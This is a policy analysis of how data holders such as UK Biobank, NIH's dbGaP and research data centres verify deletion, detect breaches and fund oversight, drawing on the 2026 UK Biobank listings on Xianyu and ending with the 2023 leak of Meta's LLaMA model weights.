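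Each contract is worth £1.25 million before tax and runs from 24 August 2026 to 23 August 2027, with a possible one-year extension, according to a summary in D3 Tenders' *Data deletion Inspections* (2026). Together, the contracts come to about £2,500 per institution. That would pay for correspondence and a few days' work on documents, but hardly for a team to visit a hospital on another continent and search its computers. Despite the contract's title, most of these inspections will probably be reviews of what institutions send in.

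Such a review improves on the form, because an IT job ticket or a deletion log is harder to produce by mistake than a tick in a box. But the institution still decides which evidence to send. In 2025 NHS England remotely audited UK Biobank itself, including how it passes NHS data on to researchers, and rated the risk low, based partly on "evidence presented during the audit". The auditors may not have asked about deletion, but about a year later UK Biobank reported that hundreds of institutions had not confirmed deleting their data.

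After the April incident, UK Biobank still relied heavily on the institution's word that data had been deleted. Second Xiangya, one of the banned hospitals, had downloaded data for its project before 2024 and had also used the platform. UK Biobank told the principal investigator to delete all of it, and the investigator confirmed having done so. The evidence that the older copies are gone is that confirmation, which came from a project that had just lost control of newer copies.

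### Recalling a dataset from 49 users

Sometimes a holder needs data back before a project ends. An institution that had supplied a study to dbGaP discovered that the files included data from a participant who had withdrawn. By then, 49 approved users had downloaded them. NIH asked all 49 to destroy their copies and every analysis they had made from them, and reports confirming that they did. NIH then removed the participant's data and posted a corrected version.

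NIH made 49 users discard their work and start again because their analyses included one person's data that it should not have distributed, even though removing one person from a large genetic study would rarely change its findings.

NIH does not say how it confirmed the destruction. It does not inspect recipients' computers, so it presumably relied on the users' replies. Those replies deserve more trust than most certificates, since the users were few, NIH knew who they were, and all had an interest in keeping their access. Complying was also easy, because NIH replaced the data it had them destroy. None of these conditions applies to someone who last used UK Biobank's data in 2018.

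NIH reports other recalls on a similar scale. It recalled one dataset from 64 users because the data covered 77 people who had not consented to broad sharing. In another case, scientists had sequenced microbes from human samples without fully removing the human DNA, and had put the results in a public archive. NIH confirmed that 35 approved users destroyed their copies, but it had no list of members of the public who might also have downloaded the files.

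UK Biobank faces a larger version of the withdrawal problem. About 2,000 participants had withdrawn completely by spring 2026, and most who left after the April incident also chose to end all further use of their data. UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP* forbids researchers to keep or continue using such data except as its policy explicitly permits. Every team with a downloaded copy has to find and delete the right rows itself, whereas on the platform the rows are on servers that UK Biobank can check.

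### What the alternatives would prove

A check on deletion can find a leftover copy, which settles the matter, or find nothing, which only makes a copy less likely. How much less depends on how often the check misses copies that exist. If a share π of institutions still have a copy, and the check misses a copy with probability *m*, the chance that an institution still has one after the check has found nothing is

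π*m* / (π*m* + 1 − π).

Suppose a fifth of institutions still have a copy of the data after their access ends. A certificate of deletion misses nearly all of them, because people sign in good faith for copies they have forgotten. If it misses 95%, an institution that has signed one still has a 19% chance of having a copy, down from 20%. Passing a document review that misses 80% would lower the chance from 20% to 17%, and passing a site visit that misses half would lower it to 11%. These miss rates are invented, but any site visit will miss a substantial share, since an inspector can search a university's servers and backups but not the laptop of someone who has left.

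UK Biobank could still use site visits to estimate how common leftover copies are, which it does not know. If 6% of institutions had a copy that an inspector would find, the chance that visits to 50 randomly chosen institutions would all find nothing is about 5%, so 50 clean visits would be fair evidence that the true figure is lower. The Oversight Committee recommended choosing institutions by risk instead, which should find more copies per visit but cannot give an overall rate. UK Biobank could choose some institutions at random and others by risk.

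A holder could also lend out the data on an encrypted drive or a locked computer and ask for it back. The holder could easily verify the return, but not whether the user had copied the data first. A computer with no network connection and no way to attach a drive would prevent most copying, but it would be similar to a Research Data Center terminal, with the added risk of theft. Shipping and maintaining such machines for users in 60 countries would also be slow.

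| Method | What the holder learns | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Signed certificate | What the investigator believes | Any copy she has forgotten, never knew about or is hiding |
| Review of documents | That someone deleted particular folders | Copies outside those folders |
| Site visit | That a search of certain computers found nothing | Copies on devices that have left the building |
| Returned hardware | That the device is back | Copies made while it was away |
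| Secure platform | That the records in the workspace are gone | Files that users exported, and photographs of the screen |

On a platform, the holder can end access without the researcher's help. DNAnexus may remove inactive or unfunded projects from UK Biobank's platform, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The investigator doesn't have to fill in a form about those files, and a student who leaves can take only what he has already exported. UK Biobank still depends on its suppliers to clear their own backups, but questioning two companies is far easier than questioning 1,500 institutions.

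The platform has not removed the need for deletion. The Oversight Committee believes that some institutions may have taken participants' records off it despite the ban, but does not say how many. As with any download, copies could remain in backups or on stray laptops. UK Biobank would first have to identify those institutions, and its best source, the export logs from DNAnexus, may be incomplete.

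## Detecting breaches, and what the breach records show

A holder that cannot confirm deletion learns about a stray copy only when somebody finds it, so any count of breaches depends on who was looking and where. NIH has published a detailed list of each violation it dealt with at dbGaP between 2007 and July 2018.

### NIH's 38 violations

By 1 July 2018 NIH had approved 42,292 requests for dbGaP data and had identified 38 violations of its policies, a rate it gives as 0.1%. NIH classed 24 of the violations as problems with how people used or got access to the data, seven as mistakes in submitting data to the archive, five as problems with the timing of a publication or talk, and two as security problems. The timing mattered because studies under NIH's older policy reserved the first results for the scientists who had collected the data.

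These types do not show who was at fault. Sorting the same cases by who made the mistake gives a more useful picture.

| Who made the mistake | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| NIH's staff, software or access committees | 12 | Swapping the consent labels on two datasets; recording a refusal as an approval |
| The researchers or institutions that supplied the data | 8 | Including people who had not agreed to broad sharing; entering the wrong publication date |
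| Approved users or their institutions | 18 | Doing research outside the approved project; sharing files; publishing too early |

Approved users and their institutions caused fewer than half of the violations. The access committees made four of NIH's twelve mistakes. For example, one committee approved a request that conflicted with participants' consent, and another approved an application that named no IT director.

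Seven of the 18 cases on the users' side involved research that the user had not described in the request. NIH suspended five of these users for three months. It suspended the other two for six months because their research also broke limits that participants had set. No suspension on the list lasted longer than six months.

In three of the 18 cases, users exposed records to people NIH had not approved. One user put data on a file-sharing site, where three outsiders downloaded them. Another gave data to a journal that wanted them for peer review, and a third posted information about participants on a public website. Most of the other cases were procedural lapses, such as e-mailing unencrypted files to approved colleagues.

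The 0.1% rate is misleading, mainly because it counts only the violations that came to NIH's attention. When NIH explains how it learned of a case, someone involved had usually noticed the problem and spoken up. One user reported his own upload within 24 hours of realising the mistake. A trainee revealed that she had submitted a conference abstract too early when she asked NIH how to acknowledge the dataset. NIH found some faults in its own files, one of them through an audit. It does not normally inspect recipients' computers and describes no case in which it discovered misuse that way, so users who hid what they were doing would probably not be on the list.

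The rate also combines the archive's own errors, such as mislabeled files, with violations by users. Someone deciding whether to trust the users needs only the rate of user violations. That rate depends on whether NIH divides by requests or by investigators, since one investigator may hold many approved requests. Suppose, for illustration, that each investigator held ten. The 42,292 requests would then belong to about 4,200 investigators, and the 18 violations by users would amount to 0.4% of investigators, compared with 0.04% of requests.

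NIH's compliance page still showed the 2018 figures in August 2026. The New York Times' *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (2026) gives a newer count, based on government records. It reports at least 63 occasions since 2007 on which NIH data went to the wrong researchers, was used for an unapproved purpose or became vulnerable to theft. The article says that NIH suspended researchers or demanded the destruction of data in dozens of these cases, but that the agency relies heavily on good-faith pledges.

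The newspaper's count of 63 incidents covers 28 genomic repositories and nearly eight more years than NIH's count of 38, so the increase does not mean that violations became more frequent. The newspaper's description of its count also leaves out early publication, which accounts for five of NIH's 38. Both figures are best read as minimums.

### The UK Biobank listings of April 2026

On Tuesday 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, e-mailed UK Biobank to report that someone was offering its participants' data on Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for private sellers. Staff opened an incident within an hour. By Friday they had examined more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers, according to the UK Biobank report on the incident. Nearly all of the listings offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that anyone can download. Some mentioned other collections,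 including All of Us and the Finnish project FinnGen, and UK Biobank warned the organisations that run them.

Three listings appeared to offer participant-level data. The government minister Ian Murray told MPs that at least one seemed to cover all 500,000 UK Biobank volunteers (*Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, 2026). Some early press reports went further, including The Next Web's *UK Biobank’s 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba*, which counted genome sequences among the data on offer. The later investigation described only tables, such as coded diagnoses.

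To find out where the data came from, staff used the codes that stand in for participants' names. UK Biobank gives each approved project its own set of codes, so the same volunteer has a different code in each project. When someone posts a few rows of data, staff can look up which project received those codes.

A few leaked rows are enough to identify the project they came from. If each project's 500,000 codes come from ten million possible numbers, a code from one project has a 5% chance of also appearing in any given other project. The chance that five codes all appear in that other project is 0.05⁵, about one in three million. Even if staff compare the five codes with 5,000 projects, they should expect only about 0.0016 false matches. They can also check the rest of each row against UK Biobank's own records.

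For one listing, staff wrote to the seller posing as potential buyers and received screenshots. For another, they asked the contractor that already searched the internet and the dark web for UK Biobank to obtain an extract. The table includes a fourth case, which a second anonymous informant reported on 25 April after the news broke.

| Project the codes belonged to | What staff examined | Explanation from the institution | UK Biobank's response |
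|---|---|---|---|
| Second Xiangya Hospital | Screenshots from the seller | A postgraduate outside the project used a registered colleague's account | Banned the hospital |
| Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, with the China-Japan Union Hospital | A screenshot in the listing | None that accounts for the screenshot | Banned both hospitals while it investigated |
| Tongji Hospital | An extract of the data | A temporary employee used a registered researcher's account | Banned the hospital |
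| Soochow University | A screenshot in a company's online training materials | None reported by June | Demanded removal, deletion and an explanation |

The Beijing case shows the limits of the method. The lead researcher at Chao-Yang contacted the seller, examined the dataset and told UK Biobank that it was not the one his project had received. UK Biobank's analysts agreed and traced it to a project at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital, which had collaborators at three other institutions. But the codes in the listing's screenshot belonged to the Beijing project, so the seller seems to have had material from two projects, and nobody has explained how. A code identifies a project, whose members may work at several institutions, but not the person who copied the file.

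Tracing a dataset to a project this way also works only if the data include the codes. The informant of 25 April supplied a sample dataset that UK Biobank could not conclusively link to any project.

UK Biobank had to rely on the hospitals to work out who was responsible. Lead researchers at Second Xiangya and Tongji each named someone who was not registered on the project. They may well be right, but this explanation also does the least damage to a hospital's permanent staff. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee could verify little of this, and it did not know who the sellers were, what motivated them or who stood to gain.

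### Why the monitoring raised no alarm

UK Biobank's contractor routinely searched for exposed data, and the company that runs its platform watched for suspicious activity, including unusual downloads. Neither noticed the exports or the listings. An independent risk expert appointed by the Committee concluded that without the tip, UK Biobank might never have known about the sale.

Once staff knew which website to check, they found two more offers of participant-level data within days just by searching for the charity's name. The contractor's searches evidently did not cover that marketplace, or covered it poorly. Language was another obstacle, so UK Biobank borrowed Chinese speakers from the China Kadoorie Biobank's team in Oxford.

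The platform company's monitoring had a different weakness, because it reviewed activity after the event. An alert the day after an export can help identify the account, but it comes too late to stop the export. The exports in this case apparently did not look unusual enough to trigger even a late alert. Tens of thousands of researchers export results, so a table of records may not stand out by its size or timing. The Committee gave no date for the exports, so it is unclear how long the data had been outside the platform before anyone told UK Biobank.

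Xtalks reported that UK Biobank has since announced limits on the size of exported files and daily checks of exports for unusual activity, and that it is setting up its own security team. Alibaba now searches for new listings related to UK Biobank and removes them, but the search depends on keywords. The Tongji listing contained so little detail that UK Biobank could not tell what was on offer until it had an extract, and a seller who left out UK Biobank's name might get past the filter.

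UK Biobank could have found the April listings with the kind of search it was already paying for, because they were on a public website and carried the charity's name. Louise Thomas, a medical imaging researcher at the University of Westminster, told the Science Media Centre that UK Biobank "cannot police the internet", and she is right that no search could cover every private chat and cloud drive.

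### A week from the tip to the Board

UK Biobank's chief executive learned about the listings on the afternoon of 15 April. The charity notified the data protection regulator, the ICO, on 17 April and the government on 20 April. The full Board heard only at about noon on 21 April, a week after the tip. On 23 April, Murray made his statement and UK Biobank shut down its platform for every user.

Many participants found out about the incident from the news. UK Biobank sent its first individual e-mails on 28 April and its last letters on 7 May. It had working e-mail addresses for about 313,000 of the 425,000 people it could contact, and it spread the messages over four days so that e-mail providers would not mistake them for spam. The Oversight Committee found that the delay in telling participants caused more dissatisfaction among them than anything else. It judged that both the Board and the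 participants should have heard sooner. A standing committee of the Board must now hear about such incidents within 24 hours.

By 22 May, 276 participants had asked to withdraw from UK Biobank. Of these, 158 had confirmed, and nine had changed their minds after talking to staff. The confirmed withdrawals were about one in 2,700 of the people it could contact. That is a low rate, though it leaves out people who were upset but stayed, and those who might refuse to join the next study.

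UK Biobank and the government both say they believe that nobody bought the data. Murray based this on what Alibaba had told the government. But Alibaba may not have seen every sale, because Xianyu does not deliver files. Sellers send them through other channels, such as a cloud drive, and a buyer could also have agreed a price and paid elsewhere. The sellers showed data to people who asked. UK Biobank's contractor obtained an extract from one listing, and the researcher at Chao-Yang reviewed a dataset from another. Perhaps nobody else asked, but the lack of recorded purchases does not establish that.

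### Files on code-sharing websites

The sale was deliberate, but accidental exposure has been far more common at UK Biobank. Researchers have posted data files by mistake along with their analysis code, mostly on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. UK Biobank knew about the danger by October 2022, when its *Use of 3rd party code-sharing repositories (e.g. GitHub)* (2022) told researchers to take considerable care and repeated that sharing participant-level data in this way was unacceptable.

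The exposures continued after the warning. Between July and December 2025, UK Biobank sent GitHub 80 legal notices asking it to remove material, according to The Next Web. medConfidential's *The latest (March 2026) Biobank mess (and consequences for everyone else)* (2026) reports that UK Biobank sends a notice only after it has tried and failed to identify or reach the researcher. If so, the 80 notices leave out every file that a researcher took down when asked, and there must have been more exposures than notices.

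Luc Rocher, an Oxford privacy researcher who has criticised UK Biobank's assurances, told the Science Media Centre in June 2026 that the biobank's data had leaked publicly "hundreds of times in the past year". He did not explain in that comment how he had counted. The figure is plausible, since 80 notices in six months is a rate of 160 a year, not counting the files that researchers removed voluntarily.

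medConfidential infers from the notices that UK Biobank does not know who its active users are. That goes a little too far. Where a file includes the codes, staff should be able to tell which project it came from. But a project's listed contact may have moved on, and the person who uploaded the file may use a nickname on GitHub. Knowing the project does not get the file taken down if nobody there answers.

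Removing files from GitHub doesn't guarantee that the data are gone. UK Biobank has also found files on other sites, including the research repository Zenodo, the Chinese site Gitee, and Software Heritage, which archives public code. Anyone could have downloaded a file before it was removed. Rocher thinks that once data are online, it is too late to audit who downloaded them.

Outsiders' searches could help UK Biobank estimate how many exposed files its staff miss. Suppose the staff find 80 files and an independent researcher finds 50, including 20 that the staff also found. The staff then caught 40% of the researcher's files. If they caught the same share of all exposed files, the total would be about 80/0.4, or 200. The true total would probably be higher, because both searches tend to find the same easy files, so the 40% overstates the share of all files that the staff caught.

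### Approved users with unapproved purposes

Some researchers keep the data to themselves but use them for a purpose the holder never approved. The physician Sabrina Derrington describes the best-known recent case in *Open Science, Counterscience, and the Limits of Trust*. A small group of researchers used American children's genetic and brain-imaging data from two federally funded studies to argue that races differ in intelligence because of inherited biology. They worked on home computers, without a university role for the purpose and without ethics board oversight. NIH had made the data available to outside researchers in 2018 and 2020.

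The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study has followed more than 10,000 young people for ten years. The study's *Good open science improves the lives of America's youth* reports that one person gave deliberately misleading information in his application and later passed the data to someone without permission. NIH alerted his institution, and he lost his access after an investigation confirmed the violations. The New York Times counted 16 papers that claimed to find racial differences in intelligence, and the ABCD Study has tried to correct readers who assumed that all 16 used its data.

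The newspaper also learned of a separate incident in 2024, in which someone improperly obtained the ABCD data.

NIH's reviewers could hardly have caught the misleading application, because they cannot test whether a stated purpose is genuine. But this group was unusually easy to detect because it published papers that anyone could compare with the approved project. A company that quietly used the same records to build a product would leave no such papers, so the published cases are probably a poor sample of misuse as a whole.

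Families were not told for a long time. ABCD Study's *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents* acknowledges that the newspaper article upset some of them and that some were dismayed not to have heard earlier. The Society for Research in Child Development (SRCD) and more than 160 scientists urged NIH to protect children's data better and to be more open with the families affected. ABCD Study's Q&A for families, *What happened that led to the New York Times article of 1/24/2026?*, emphasises that no names, addresses or other identifying information were breached. This is true, but it does not answer families who object to what the researchers did with the data, whether or not anyone could recognise their child.

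The dispute over insurance companies' use of UK Biobank data, which led 31 participants to withdraw, is different because UK Biobank had allowed that use under the volunteers' broad consent. An approved use breaks no rule, so a count of violations would never include it. Whether it counts as misuse depends on how sound the approval was. medConfidential (2026) has therefore asked UK Biobank's Board whether it is satisfied with the application process, and what it knew, and when, about applications that had raised questions.

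### Few recorded incidents: safety or silence

There is too little public evidence to estimate how often incidents occur in the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers or in comparable secure services in Europe. Their design makes large leaks unlikely, because researchers never hold a file that they could post or lose.

Smaller disclosures are harder for outsiders to detect. A cleared table might reveal one firm's sales, or a researcher might remember a record and talk about it. Neither would leave a file online for a journalist to find, and usually only the agency would be able to notice. Outsiders exposed much at UK Biobank, but they can see little of what happens in a closed room.

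Even a record with no incidents would leave the true rate uncertain. If 600 projects finish without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5% per project, because at that rate 600 clean projects would occur by chance about one time in twenty. This assumes that the agency notices every incident. If it notices only half, the upper limit doubles to about 1%. Both figures are above the 0.1% that NIH reports for dbGaP, though the units differ.

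Reported incident counts can rank two regimes in the wrong order. A holder that has ten breaches a year and detects a fifth of them reports two, while a holder that has three and detects them all reports three and looks worse. To judge whether a low count reflects few breaches or poor detection, an outsider would need to know how the holder looks for breaches and what share of planted test breaches it finds.

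The public can't always read breach reports in full. On 7 April 2026, a week before the tip about Xianyu, the ICO decided a request for details of the personal data breaches that UK Biobank had reported to it. The outcome in the ICO's *IC-491869-W4D0* (2026) was "Information partially withheld". There can be good reasons to withhold such details, for example if they would help an attacker, but the public then cannot judge how often breaches happen.

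### The case for continuous oversight

In September 2026, the ethicists Inoue and Jennifer Viberg Johansson argued that data holders put too much of their effort into the decision to grant access. The UK Biobank incident began after approval, so stricter review of applications alone could not have prevented it. They call for "continuous governance", in which the holder keeps monitoring and supporting users, and stops them if necessary, for as long as they have the data.

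One proposal would give data holders the power to demand reports on use, read audit logs, control the release of results, review risky projects again and suspend access during an investigation. Funders would require a plan for what happens to data after access begins. The public could see who is using the data and for what purpose, for example on a dashboard.

Oversight would be stricter for riskier uses, such as some transfers abroad or the training of AI models, and routine work would go through quickly. The argument for this is that researchers who find a secure system slow or awkward tend to work around it by storing files locally or sending them informally. Sharing a login may be another shortcut, if registering a new colleague takes longer than the work itself. In that case, a stricter rule could encourage the kind of login sharing that let outsiders into two of the UK Biobank projects.

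They also question whether a holder should answer every incident by stressing that the data were de-identified. Participants may feel wronged because records they gave for medical research ended up on a marketplace, even if no buyer could identify them. The ABCD families' reaction supports this.

UK Biobank already had many of the recommended safeguards, which is a difficulty for the argument. It collected annual reports, compared publications with approved projects, could suspend anyone, and had a supplier monitoring the platform. Its Oversight Committee describes the institutions' annual declarations as a "real-time mechanism" for oversight. But a lead researcher who did not know about a borrowed account would have signed the declaration honestly. Checks that did not depend on the recipient's word would have helped, such as inspecting the contents of exported files or flagging accounts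 suddenly used from a new place.

Inoue and Viberg Johansson acknowledge that their viewpoint is based on one illustrative case. They do not estimate how many breaches their measures would prevent or what the measures would cost. They warn that poorer institutions may struggle to pay for secure systems and audits, and that oversight should not become an excuse for excessive government access to the data.

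Twelve of the 38 violations on NIH's list for dbGaP were the archive's own errors. NIH found one of the more complicated ones by auditing its own files, where bundles of supposedly unrestricted documents contained participants' individual health information. It then wrote automated checks to catch the same fault. Continuous oversight of this kind needs no cooperation from users, so a holder of model weights can begin with its own labels, software and committees.

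## Paying for the regime

The continuous oversight that Inoue and Viberg Johansson propose would need staff, software and lawyers. Data holders already pay for some of this work and pass different parts of the cost on to users, universities, charities and taxpayers.

| Cost | UK Biobank | dbGaP | Research Data Centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing applications | UK Biobank, mainly from access fees | NIH, and the universities whose officials sign | The agencies that hold the records, partly from project fees |
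| Legal work | UK Biobank and recipient institutions | NIH and universities | Agencies and host institutions |
| Computers and storage | Wellcome and Amazon Web Services, while users pay for their own computing | NIH for the archive, universities for the copies | Agencies and host institutions |
| Output checking | UK Biobank | Nobody, since users take the data away | The Census Bureau, which its partners reimburse |
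| Monitoring and incidents | UK Biobank | Universities first, then NIH | Mainly the agencies |

### UK Biobank: fees on top of grants

UK Biobank charges by the kind of data a project needs. Three years of access costs £3,000 for questionnaires and linked health records (Tier 1), £6,000 with genotypes and blood tests added (Tier 2), and £9,000 with scans and whole genomes added (Tier 3), according to UK Biobank. Each extra institution costs £1,000. Students and researchers in poorer countries pay £500. British institutions pay 20% VAT on top, which they cannot always reclaim. Users also pay for computing, storing files they upload and moving results off the platform, but not for storing UK Biobank's own data.

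UK Biobank's *Costs & financial support* describes these fees as recovering only the extra cost of handling an application. In the year to September 2025, UK Biobank earned £7.9 million from data access, about a third of the £23.5 million it spent on its core work, which includes maintaining the collection, linking it to health records and giving researchers access. The share was almost the same a year earlier, because costs rose nearly as fast as fee income. Technology support rose fastest, from £1.6 million to £3.0 million across the whole charity, while legal support cost £0.9 million.

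Grants and donations pay for most of the rest. Wellcome's support for the platform has grown from £20 million to £30 million, and UK Biobank's main funders have committed £52 million towards its core work up to June 2029. UK Biobank's *Research Analysis Platform 2.0* (2025) estimates that the six-year contract for the next platform will run from October 2027 to September 2033. The charity will probably have to sign it with core funding secured for less than the first two years.

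Output checking adds a new cost. UK Biobank's *"Airlock" Output Checking System* (2026) estimated that the part of the automated system that judges each file would cost £2 million before VAT over three years. That is about £175 a year for each of the 3,800 projects in progress, excluding the interface and the staff who review unclear files. Checking by hand would cost far more. If each of the 80 or more checkers cost £50,000 a year, the total would be at least £4 million a year, or about £1,050 per project. Over three years, that would exceed the entire Tier 1 fee.

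The two contracts for checking that old downloads have been deleted cost £2.5 million for one year, more than the estimated price of the file-judging software for three years.

### dbGaP: free data, costly computers

NIH charges researchers nothing for dbGaP data and pays for the archive and its committees. A university that downloads the data must pay for computers that meet the security standard NIH introduced in 2025. Much of that cost is fixed, because a university needs the same access controls, logs and trained staff whether three or thirty groups use the system.

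NIH can raise this standard without paying for the computers that must meet it, which fits the complaints about the standard in the comments NIH collected. UK Biobank has the opposite problem, because it pays for stricter checks on its platform out of its own budget.

### Research Data Centers: several bills

A project in a Research Data Center can involve separate charges from each agency and from the Center itself. The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Network Fees* explains that the Bureau does not charge researchers directly for its data. Its partner organisations reimburse it for the Center's administrator, the review of outputs and some related costs, and they may pass these costs on through an access fee. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics does not charge for its data either.

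The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, expects its fiscal 2027 rates to be $7,744 for a project's first year and $2,032 for each later year. The first-year fee is higher because it covers contracting and background investigations, and the research group pays it before those investigations start. The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) charges at least $3,000 per project, plus $1,800 for a Special Sworn Status application. According to NCHS's *Fees and Invoicing*, the fees in many cases do not recover the full cost.

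The main academic users of Canada's research data centres do not pay for access themselves. According to the Canadian Research Data Centre Network (CRDCN), a project at a member university costs C$3,620 a year, which the network or the university pays.

### A three-year project in each regime

Suppose a professor, a postdoctoral researcher and a doctoral student at one university begin a three-year project. The table makes these assumptions:

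- For UK Biobank, the university is British, needs Tier 3 data and cannot reclaim VAT.
- For UK Biobank and dbGaP, the group uses $2,600 (£2,000) of computing and storage a year, at $1.30 to the pound.
- For dbGaP, the university spends $150,000 a year on a secure system that 30 groups share.
- For the Research Data Centers, the host university covers the Center's access fee, all three people need Special Sworn Status, and BEA's later-year fee stays at its 2027 level.

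| Regime | Fees per year | Computing per year | Share of secure system per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank, Tier 3 | $4,680 | $2,600 | Included | $7,280 |
| dbGaP | $0 | $2,600 | $5,000 | $7,600 |
| Research Data Center, BEA data | $3,936 | Included | Included | $3,936 |
| Research Data Center, NCHS data | At least $2,800 | Included | Included | At least $2,800 |
| Research Data Center, Census data only | $0 | Included | Included | $0 |

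The totals leave out staff time and travel. UK Biobank's fee is £10,800 with VAT, or £3,600 a year. The annual NCHS figure is the sum of $3,000 and three applications at $1,800 each, divided by three.

On these assumptions, the archive that charges no fees costs slightly more to use than the one with the highest fees. The dbGaP figure depends heavily on how many groups share the secure system. With three groups instead of 30, each would pay $50,000 a year for it and $52,600 in total. dbGaP might therefore be cheap for a large medical school but unaffordable for a small college. The Census figure is zero only because the group's university pays for the Center.

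The Medical Research Council's *Purchase Order 4050909666* records £10,500 in 2023, at UK Biobank's list prices, for Tier 3 access with an additional institution. The council is also one of UK Biobank's founding funders, so some of the fee income is public research money that has passed through a second public budget.

### Whether fees keep people out

UK Biobank raised its prices in April 2021. Before then, researchers paid £250 to apply for each project, £1,500 for data and £500 for large files such as scans and genetic data, according to Medicines Discovery Catapult's *Data Access Quick Guide UK Biobank* (2020). The most expensive standard package went from £2,250 to £9,000. The number of new projects still rose, from about 440 in 2020 to about 1,390 in 2025, but UK Biobank also made its data more valuable over this period by releasing exomes, whole genomes and protein measurements. The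 figures don't show how many more projects there would have been at the old price, but they make it hard to argue that the fee puts off most established research groups.

The evidence is different for poorer countries. Devex's *'World's most comprehensive' health database opens to LMIC researchers* points out that even the reduced £500 fee can exceed a researcher's average monthly salary there. In 2023 UK Biobank set up a fund of around $90,000, financed by drug companies, to pay that fee. By August 2025 it had supported 60 projects at an average of about $650 each, and it now supports more than half of the ongoing projects in the countries it covers. Some of those projects might have found the money elsewhere, but such heavy use of small grants suggests that the fee was an obstacle. Removing it was cheap, since the whole fund is worth less than 1% of one year's data access fees.

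Fees can also give researchers a reason to request less data. A group that needs only questionnaire answers saves £6,000 by leaving out the genomes. But UK Biobank based its tiers broadly on the size of the datasets, and the cheapest tier includes linked health records, among them the hospital diagnoses that *The Guardian* matched to a volunteer. The prices therefore do nothing to discourage requests for some of the most revealing records. UK Biobank does discourage downloads by charging groups with an exemption the Tier 3 fee whichever data they take.

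Charging for each user ties income to the work that user creates, but it also gives a group a reason to share one login. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, charges for each "seat" on its research platform to pay for security, monitoring and training, according to its *Chronic Conditions Warehouse (CCW) Virtual Research Data Center (VRDC) Fees* (2026). UK Biobank does not charge for extra researchers at the same institution, so price does not explain why outsiders used colleagues' accounts there in April 2026. BEA avoids the problem by charging per project.

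### Whether free access means weak checking

The dbGaP record partly supports this claim. NIH relies on universities' signed statements about their computers, and twelve of the 38 violations it recorded were its own mistakes. But UK Biobank charged fees for years and still did not check outputs when its data went on sale. The Census Bureau does not charge researchers directly, and it reviews results before they leave a Center.

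The difference seems to be whether the budget includes money for checking outputs. The Census Bureau's partners reimburse it for reviewing outputs. CMS's annual project fee covers a set number of output reviews, which pays for the checkers and encourages researchers to export only what they need. UK Biobank's fee covered handling applications, and the charity had to find separate funding for an output checker.

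When fees don't cover an agency's costs, it loses money on each project, so a tight budget gives it a reason to accept fewer projects or review them more slowly. Higher fees would remove that reason but make access harder for poorer groups. Canada's arrangement avoids both problems for members of its network, though researchers at universities outside it may not benefit.

### Whether fee income weakens sanctions

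A data holder that depends on its users' money might hesitate to ban them. UK Biobank's 3,800 projects bring in £7.9 million a year, or about £2,100 each on average, so banning four hospitals cost the charity very little. The charity also kept its whole platform closed for months, which put far more income at risk.

The pressure may be stronger when many users break a rule at once. Barring the roughly 700 institutions that had not confirmed deletion could have cost UK Biobank a noticeable share of its fees, and its strategy was to increase both researcher numbers and fee income. But a charity that exists to promote research would have been reluctant to bar hundreds of institutions even if access had been free. NIH earns nothing from dbGaP users, and none of its listed suspensions lasted more than six months. Lenient sanctions can therefore be explained without fee income.

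### What a failure costs

The closure of UK Biobank's platform interrupted income as well as research. UK Biobank invoiced £12.2 million for approved applications in the year before the incident. At that rate, seven months without new projects would hold up as much as £7 million. Most of this is probably delayed rather than lost, because many groups will apply once they can. UK Biobank also added six free months to every project, worth about £3.9 million at the previous year's rate of fee income.

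UK Biobank had £7.9 million in free reserves in September 2025. Its trustees hold reserves partly to cover a drop in access fees or an unplanned adverse event, and the incident involved both.

In *Ongoing closure of the UKB-RAP*, Collins waived users' charges for the idle platform, but their files were still stored on Amazon's servers, so UK Biobank or its suppliers had to pay for the storage. New projects were due a £1,000 computing credit until summer 2026, but the platform was closed for the last months of the offer.

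Other costs will continue after the platform reopens. Besides the new security team, the Oversight Committee wants UK Biobank to keep a mailing service on permanent standby that can contact every participant on the same day.

Researchers probably bore the largest cost, which does not appear in UK Biobank's accounts. UK Biobank notified more than 28,000 of them of the closure, but about 3,000 used the platform in a typical month. If each of those 3,000 costs an employer £5,000 a month and lost only a tenth of their working time over seven months, the loss would be £10.5 million, more than UK Biobank earned from data access in a year. Waived charges and longer projects do not replace the wages of a postdoctoral researcher whose contract ended while the platform was shut.

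## How restricted model weights have been shared so far

AI developers have shared restricted models in two ways. Some send approved applicants a copy of the weights, much as dbGaP sends out genomic files, though the best-known attempt to do this failed within about a week. Others keep the weights and give approved customers hosted access, which is closer to a secure platform.

### LLaMA and its leak

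On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations. They had to request access and accept a non-commercial licence. A week later someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and CyberScoop reported that copies spread quickly.

The link led to a torrent, a way of sharing files in which downloaders also pass pieces of the file to each other. No single website holds the file, so removing it from one site does not stop the copying. People also uploaded LLaMA to GitHub and to Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Meta responded with takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, as UK Biobank does when researchers expose its files.

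Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left a unique identifier in the files, which Meta could use to find out whose copy had been leaked. But identifying the leaker would not have recovered the leaked copies.

Users soon ran the models on modest equipment. One person ran the 65-billion-weight version on a single data-centre chip, and the programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-weight version on a laptop. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer, turned the smaller version into a chatbot, which users prompted to produce hate speech. Ortega said he had downloaded the model legitimately. If so, Meta's approval process would not have prevented this misuse even without the leak.

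Meta told reporters that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", but defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. The leak shows that a licence can do little to protect a useful file once many people hold it. If Meta had approved 1,000 applicants, each applicant's chance of leaking the file would have had to be about one in 20,000 or less to keep the overall chance of a leak below 5%.

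### AlphaFold 3

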